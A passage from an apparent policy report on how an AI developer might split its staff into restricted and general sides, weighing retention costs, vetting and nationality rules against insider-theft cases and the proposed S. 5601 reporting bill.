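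But staff can be discontented even when few resign. The day after Google announced the contract in April, Liguori stopped working for a time by combining sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She resigned about six months later. Staff can also organise without leaving. Fortune (2026) reported that by May, two unions had asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's roughly 1,000 UK employees.

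### Admitted staff who tire of the rules

People with security clearances already live with some of the restrictions Ruth would face. Most figures on how they feel about their jobs come from ClearanceJobs, whose respondents may be more interested in changing jobs than the average clearance holder.

ClearanceJobs reported that 83 percent of respondents to one of its surveys were at least somewhat likely to change jobs within a year. But its *2025 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2025) puts the share who had switched employers for better pay in the previous year at just over 13 percent. The second figure excludes moves for other reasons, but the gap is still large. A developer that surveys its own restricted staff should expect many more people to consider leaving than to leave.

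Cleared workers who move mostly stay in cleared work. FedAgent's *Salary for Workers with Security Clearances Rises to Record* describes a survey in which 79 percent of respondents expected some kind of career move within a year, but only 13 percent thought they would likely leave the cleared industry within five years. This suggests that many want a better employer more than they want to escape the rules. But the people who most disliked the rules may have already left or never applied.

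People with higher clearances earn more on average. In ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026), people with a Defense Department Secret clearance averaged $107,439, and those with Top Secret and access to compartmented intelligence averaged $139,261. Experience or location may partly explain the difference, since the report also shows higher pay for senior staff and around Washington. The pay figures are self-reported, and *What a Security Clearance Is Actually Worth* notes that federal wage data doesn't isolate a clearance premium.

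These figures are a poor guide to what an AI developer would have to pay. According to Mint, researchers with competing offers have commanded packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so an extra $30,000 would hardly influence them. Many AI researchers also expect to publish, and ClearanceJobs' figures don't show how much more they would want to be paid to give that up.

### How many people a split might cost

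The invented company has 300 technical staff on temporary visas. If a US-person rule kept them all off the restricted side, some who would otherwise have stayed would leave. The table shows the result for three assumed increases in the yearly departure rate. The last column is for a case in which five of the 300 are each the only person who understands some important system, and are as likely to leave as the rest.

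| Increase in yearly departures | Extra people lost | Chance of losing at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 15 | 23% |
| 10 percentage points | 30 | 41% |
| 20 percentage points | 60 | 67% |

These losses come on top of ordinary turnover, so if 10 percent of the 300 would have left anyway, the company would lose 45, 60 or 90 people in total. Only about 2 percent of the researchers in Carnegie's sample left the country each year, so even a 5-point increase would probably include some people moving to other US employers. If the government imposed the same rule on every developer, fewer people would have a reason to move to another US employer, but more might go abroad.

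The number who feel excluded also depends on where the company draws its line. In the earlier example, a US-person rule at the middle line excluded 60 people. Applied only to them, the same three rates would mean three, six or 12 extra departures. The other 240 might still mind, because the rule would limit the jobs open to them later.

Losing a few specialists can matter more than the total number of people who leave. Managers could gradually replace 30 people who left product teams across the company, but a whole team might have to stop work if it lost the one person who could repair the training data pipeline. The five specialists are also likely to get better offers than most of their colleagues, so the chances in the table are probably too low.

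A departing specialist may also help a competitor. Emarat Al Youm reports that of the ten people in Carnegie's sample who moved to China, two founded start-ups and two took senior positions at technology companies. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI in 2025 and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent three months after joining it. No published evidence suggests that limits on access made him leave. But an excluded researcher who had worked on core training before the split would still remember the company's methods, so limiting access could drive some people who know its secrets to a rival.

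### What might persuade people to stay

No remedy works for everyone, because someone who can't join the restricted side has a different complaint from someone who wants to leave it.

| Remedy | Excluded by nationality | Refuse an investigation | Tired of the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with permanent residence | Removes the barrier under a US-person rule | No effect | No effect |
| Individual review and appeal | Helps if the company sets the test | May help if they object to one question | Little effect |
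| Clear criteria | Reduce fear and rumours | Show what an investigation would cover | Show which rules still apply |
| Important work on the general side | Gives them a reason to stay | Gives them a reason to stay | Gives them somewhere to go |
| Equal promotion paths | Prevent a permanent ceiling | Prevent a permanent ceiling | Let them move without losing rank |
| Higher pay | Little effect | Little effect | Compensates for the burden |

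Helping employees on visas get permanent residence is the most complete solution, provided the test is US-person status and not a clearance. It also addresses a known cause of departures, since the Carnegie researchers list visa uncertainty among the obstacles for Chinese scientists who wanted to stay. The process can take years, so the company should start soon after it hires someone, before any order arrives. It should offer the same help to people of every nationality to avoid creating a discrimination problem.

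Clear criteria are easy to provide, and the survey of Chinese-origin scientists gives some support for them. Among respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. People who felt unsafe were also more likely to consider leaving, even after Xie and colleagues accounted for rank and field. The survey doesn't prove that clearer rules would have kept anyone, because people who already want to leave may notice more threats. Still, a developer should tell staff exactly which foreign contacts they must report and what happens after an honest mistake. It should also tell Daniel privately why he doesn't have access, so he doesn't have to guess.

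An appeal needs a deadline of perhaps 30 days and a decision-maker who wasn't involved in the refusal. It can't change a legal requirement, and the company should tell staff this before they appeal.

Important work on the general side could help all three groups, because it gives people something to do there besides wait for access. The general side needs research projects with their own computing budget, results that staff can publish, and leaders the chief executive listens to. No known retention study has tested this at an AI developer. It would probably do more for Daniel than a bonus, since his main complaint is that the interesting work happens elsewhere. The company must also restrict no more research than it needs to, or the general side won't have enough important work left.

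Both sides should have the same promotion grades and salaries. A panel considering Ruth for promotion needs at least one member who has access to her results and doesn't report to her manager. A panel considering Daniel should judge him by what he achieved with the models and data he was allowed to use. Ruth should also be able to return to the general side after two or three years without losing her grade. Expiry dates on secrets would help her, because she could publish a method once its restriction lapsed.

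Higher pay suits the restricted side best. ClearanceJobs reports that 67 percent of cleared workers in one survey named it as the main thing that would make them happier at work. FedAgent reports that cleared staff who can't work remotely want bonuses and extra holiday to make up for it. These are stated preferences, and pay would probably not have changed Kalinowski's mind. Daniel would also see a large premium for everyone on the restricted side as a sign that the company values his work less. The company should instead pay for specific burdens, such as working in a windowless room or giving up publication, and pay the same amount to anyone on the general side who accepts a similar limit.

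## Checking what the split stops and what it costs

The thefts that a split prevents are harder to measure than the delays and departures it causes. One way to judge an admission rule is to check whether it would have kept people who betrayed an employer, or are accused of it, away from what they took or allegedly took.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against him. On September 30, 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. The complaint alleges that Alfozan, who had no authority to enter the room, planted it.

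The device was a $24 microcontroller with a microphone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Prosecutors say that Alfozan asked an internal tool where leaders and outside partners met, and that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build such a recorder. The room had no camera in late September, but one installed by early October allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that, the same day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room.

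Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. He faces no espionage or trade-secret charge. In mid-November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. On November 24, they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond that day. Prosecutors asked the court to reverse the decision, and a hearing was due on December 3 (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). His trial is scheduled for January 20, 2027, but his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

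Alfozan is a Saudi citizen who became a permanent resident in 2020, so a US-person rule would have admitted him to a restricted side. A citizens-only rule would have kept him out, but only until he became a citizen. He had a naturalisation interview scheduled for November 6, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

Private vetting would have had more evidence to consider. The Los Angeles Times found that a Riyadh investment firm listed him as a venture partner, and that he had said on a podcast that he wanted to build expertise in the United States before returning home. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. His lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. Many honest engineers have side work abroad and plan to return home eventually, so a reviewer who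 rejected everyone with this profile would mostly reject harmless people. Requiring employees to report recruitment attempts would be fairer, because the company could judge him on whether he had reported them rather than on his friendships.

But none of the three rules would have kept him out of the conference room. He already had no permission to be there, and an engineer on the general side of a split company could walk into the same room if he could open the door. More useful measures would have been a lock, regular searches for devices and an internal assistant that didn't help every employee locate executive meetings.

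Even a lock might not have prevented all the alleged recordings. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* quotes a filing that describes recordings from throughout September. If that is right, some of them predate the device behind the television. It is unclear whether Alfozan took part in any of the meetings he allegedly recorded, but if he did, keeping him out of executive rooms would not have prevented those recordings. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, so a split that restricted access only to the weights would have protected something he isn't accused of stealing.

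### Google and Twitter

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology for China's benefit. The US Department of Justice announced the original charges in *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, alleging that he was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies at the time of the thefts. A citizens-only rule would have excluded him, but a US-person rule would have done so only if he had no green card, and the description "Chinese national" doesn't establish whether he had one. Checks on outside work might have exposed him, and an alarm for bulk copying could have limited the loss whatever his immigration status.

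In an older case at Twitter, a US citizen and a Saudi citizen allegedly both worked for the Saudi government. The San Francisco Examiner's *Two former Twitter employees, Saudi businessman accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* describes the 2019 complaint. Ahmad Abouammo, the US citizen, managed media partnerships and allegedly gave a Saudi official private information about two of the kingdom's critics. Ali Alzabarah, the Saudi, was an engineer who allegedly accessed more than 6,000 accounts without authorisation in about six months. He left for Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him and has not stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022.

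A citizens-only rule would have kept out Alzabarah but not Abouammo. Limiting access could have hindered both. Twitter chose that remedy and, according to the complaint, restricted user information from December 2015 to staff who needed it for their duties. Abouammo allegedly kept helping the Saudis after he left by passing requests to former colleagues, so a company also has to tell staff how to handle requests from people who used to work there.

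Insiders can also work together. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges alleging that three engineers conspired to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. Two conspirators on the same team could defeat a two-person rule by approving each other's requests.

### Citizens who passed the strictest test

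Ana Montes, a US citizen and the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, spied for Cuba for about 16 years until the FBI arrested her in 2001. She had a high clearance and had passed a polygraph. She memorised what she read and typed it up at home, mostly avoiding carrying documents out of the building. Her job required much of that information, so tighter need-to-know rules would have reduced what she could pass on but would not have stopped her.

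Jack Teixeira, an IT worker in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, also held a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents to an online chat group and received a 15-year sentence in 2024. His job was to keep computers running, which didn't require reading most of that intelligence. Supervisors had noticed him looking at it and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

| Person and status | Asset and method | Would a nationality rule have mattered? | Would vetting have mattered? | Would limited access have mattered? |
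|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, Saudi citizen with a green card (charged) | Conversations, allegedly by hidden recorder | Citizens-only: yes, for restricted work; US-person: no | Possibly, through his foreign ties | Only if it included locks and searches |
| Ding, Chinese national (convicted) | AI documents, copied in bulk | Citizens-only: yes; US-person: depends on his status | Possibly, through his alleged outside work | Probably |
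| Alzabarah, Saudi citizen (charged, fled) | User data, allegedly through internal systems | Citizens-only: yes; US-person: depends on his status | Unclear | Probably |
| Abouammo, US citizen (convicted) | User data, through his job | No | Possibly, if repeated after hiring | Probably |
| Montes, US citizen with a clearance (convicted) | Intelligence, mostly by memory | No | She passed it | Partly |
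| Teixeira, US citizen with a clearance (convicted) | Intelligence documents, posted online | No | He passed it, and supervisors saw later warnings | Yes |

These cases show how each rule can fail. They can't show how often, because they are a handful of well-known examples.

### Why spy cases don't give a rate by nationality

Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) draws on a much larger set of cases. She wrote it for PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, and it covers American citizens who spied between 1947 and 2007. Of those who began after 1990, 37 percent had no security clearance. Two-thirds of that group volunteered, so a company that only teaches staff to recognise recruiters will not address the more common case, in which the employee makes the approach. The group was also more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised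 citizens and to have foreign ties.

Herbig's figures give some support to asking about foreign ties, but less to a citizens-only rule, since naturalised citizens would pass it. The figures don't show that clearances are useless, because people whom investigators turned away had less opportunity to spy, and people with clearances had more secrets to sell.

The study can't compare citizens with foreigners, because everyone in it was a citizen. Adding prosecutions of foreign nationals wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 8,000 citizens and 2,000 foreign nationals have access to secrets, and one person in 200 in each group betrays their employer, which makes 40 citizens and ten foreigners. If investigators watch foreigners more closely, they might catch six of the ten but only four of the 40. In the public record, foreigners would then appear six times as likely to betray their employers, although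 the true rates were identical.

The error could also go the other way if a foreign service trains its agents well enough that investigators rarely catch them. To estimate the real rates, a researcher would need to know how many people in each group had access, which companies could supply, and what share of the betrayals in each group went undetected, which nobody knows.

Prosecutors' choices further distort the record. An American who takes training methods to a U.S. rival may face only a civil lawsuit, while a foreigner who takes the same methods home may be federally indicted and appear in later lists of cases.

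### Trustworthier people or fewer people

A split can reduce risk by selecting people who are less likely to betray the company, or simply by giving fewer people access. Companies easily credit selection for a reduction in risk that came from giving fewer people access.

At the invented company, 240 people could open the storage holding the next model's weights, but only 12 needed to move them. The table is based on the assumptions that each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing the weights and that good vetting would halve that chance.

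| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 240 people with access | 12 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 21% | 1.2% |
| Vetting halves each person's risk | 11% | 0.6% |

Cutting the number of people reduces the risk far more here than vetting them. A US-person rule that removed 120 of the 240 would also bring the risk down to 11 percent, even if the foreign staff were exactly as trustworthy as the Americans, and so would removing 120 people by lottery. A developer that credits its nationality rule with improving security should therefore compare it with an equally large cut based on who needs access.

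A spy service might concentrate on the 12 people who are left. If that raised each person's risk tenfold, to 1 percent, the chance of a theft would be about 11 percent, roughly half of what it was with 240 people. Vetting and monitoring are most worthwhile for this group, which is small enough that the company can afford to do them properly.

Reducing access also helps against hackers. An outsider who takes over an employee's account gets whatever access the employee was cleared for. The Indian Express reports that Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said in late October 2026 that it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. Careful hiring does little against such an attack, but keeping secrets out of widely shared channels limits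 what the attacker can find.

### Six measures for a board or auditor

A board can ask for figures on how the split is working, since it can't observe betrayal directly. The numbers below are examples for the invented company. A real developer should set its own, using records from before the split.

| Measure | Acceptable reading | Bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| People with access to each asset | 12 can copy the weights | 30 can a year later, with no new work to explain it |
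| Exceptions granted | Two a month, each with an end date | 20 a month, most of them renewed |
| Days waiting for admission | 30 on average, 60 for the slowest tenth | 90 on average, with projects stopped |
| Work needing an escort or go-between | 5% of repairs | 40% of repairs |
| Transfers across the line | 50 questions a week, most answered within a day | A three-week queue, or almost no questions |
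| Yearly departures by group | About 10% on both sides | 20% among excluded staff, 10% elsewhere |

The first measure should be the number of working accounts, including those of contractors and AI agents. The company should also record why it granted each exception. Twenty exceptions for the same repair tool mean the split is in the wrong place, but if twenty exceptions went to senior managers because they didn't want to wait, the rule applies only to junior staff.

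Employees who learn that nobody answers their requests across the split will stop making them. The company will then lose weeks of work without any entry in a log, and the low number of transfers can look like good security. An auditor should therefore interview a few people on each side about problems they didn't report.

Departure rates in small groups need similar care. If two of the 12 custodians leave, the rate is 17 percent, but that may be chance. The company should compare departure rates among people who applied and failed, people a legal rule excluded, and people who never needed access. Counting everyone on the general side together could hide a large loss among the 60 people who wanted restricted work.

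The six measures don't show whether a determined person could get around the controls, so the company also has to test the controls directly. A trusted employee could ask the internal assistant for a restricted method, or leave a harmless recorder in a meeting room and see how long it takes someone to find it. OpenAI estimates that it found the device behind the television after about two days. But if prosecutors are right about the other recordings, some recording went unnoticed for weeks.

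The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for expert attack exercises as the second most cost-effective AI security priority. Some of the paper's authors sell such exercises, but the case for them doesn't depend on the ranking. An auditor should also ask which internal tools have changed since their last security review. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that the company had not regularly reviewed tools such as its sandboxes, the isolated systems where researchers test models. They said employees often modified these tools. OpenAI says it now conducts regular reviews.

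### When to narrow or end the split

A year without a known theft is weak evidence that a split works. In the example above, the company would have a 79 percent chance of a year without a theft if all 240 people had access, and a 99 percent chance if only 12 did. With all 240, it would still have a 30 percent chance of five such years in a row. A theft may also have gone undetected.

The decision to keep a restriction therefore has to rest mainly on what it protects, how it performs in tests and what it costs. A developer should narrow the restricted side when:

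- people on it haven't used their access for three months;
- most exceptions concern one task that it could move to the general side;
- escorts or go-betweens spend much of their time on material that would be harmless if it leaked.

The company should end a restriction altogether once it has retired the model or a rival has published the method. It should also end one that keeps failing its tests after repairs. If ordinary staff can still get the secret from the internal assistant, the company is maintaining a restriction that mainly stops honest people from asking questions. If the secret is more valuable, the company should put a new control in place before removing the old one.

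Many departures or long waits may justify removing a nationality rule that no law requires, while keeping the limit of 12 people. They don't alone justify opening access to the weights. If the law or a contract imposes a restriction, the company can't end it alone, but it can reduce the amount of work the restriction covers or ask for a licence.

### What S. 5601 would require

A bill in the US Senate would make some developers report on their security to the Pentagon. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA.

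The bill covers companies that have or seek AI contracts with the Defense Department worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, or use a model from a company that did. A defense contractor that builds on a frontier developer's model might therefore have to report too, while a developer with no large Pentagon business would not.

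The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue detailed rules. Covered companies would then report:

- their policies and measures on personnel vetting, insider threats, access controls, supply chains and the protection of model weights;
- known or suspected incidents that materially affect the security of their models, such as espionage, theft or sabotage.

They would submit this with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. Anything that posed an acute national security risk would require notice within 72 hours, and the Secretary would have seven days to tell the armed services committees of both houses.

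A 72-hour deadline is short for an insider case. If it had run from September 30, when OpenAI found the recorder, the notice would have been due on October 3, two days before the camera filmed Alfozan at the television. The company might have had to report before it knew who was responsible. It might also have argued that no notice was due, since a recording of a business meeting doesn't obviously pose an acute national security risk.

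As summarized here, the bill does not require a company to split its workforce or exclude anyone by nationality. A company could also describe an excellent vetting policy while 240 people kept access to the weights. The Secretary could find this out by asking how many people have access to each asset and how many exceptions there are.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and no vote on it was publicly known as of December 2026. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
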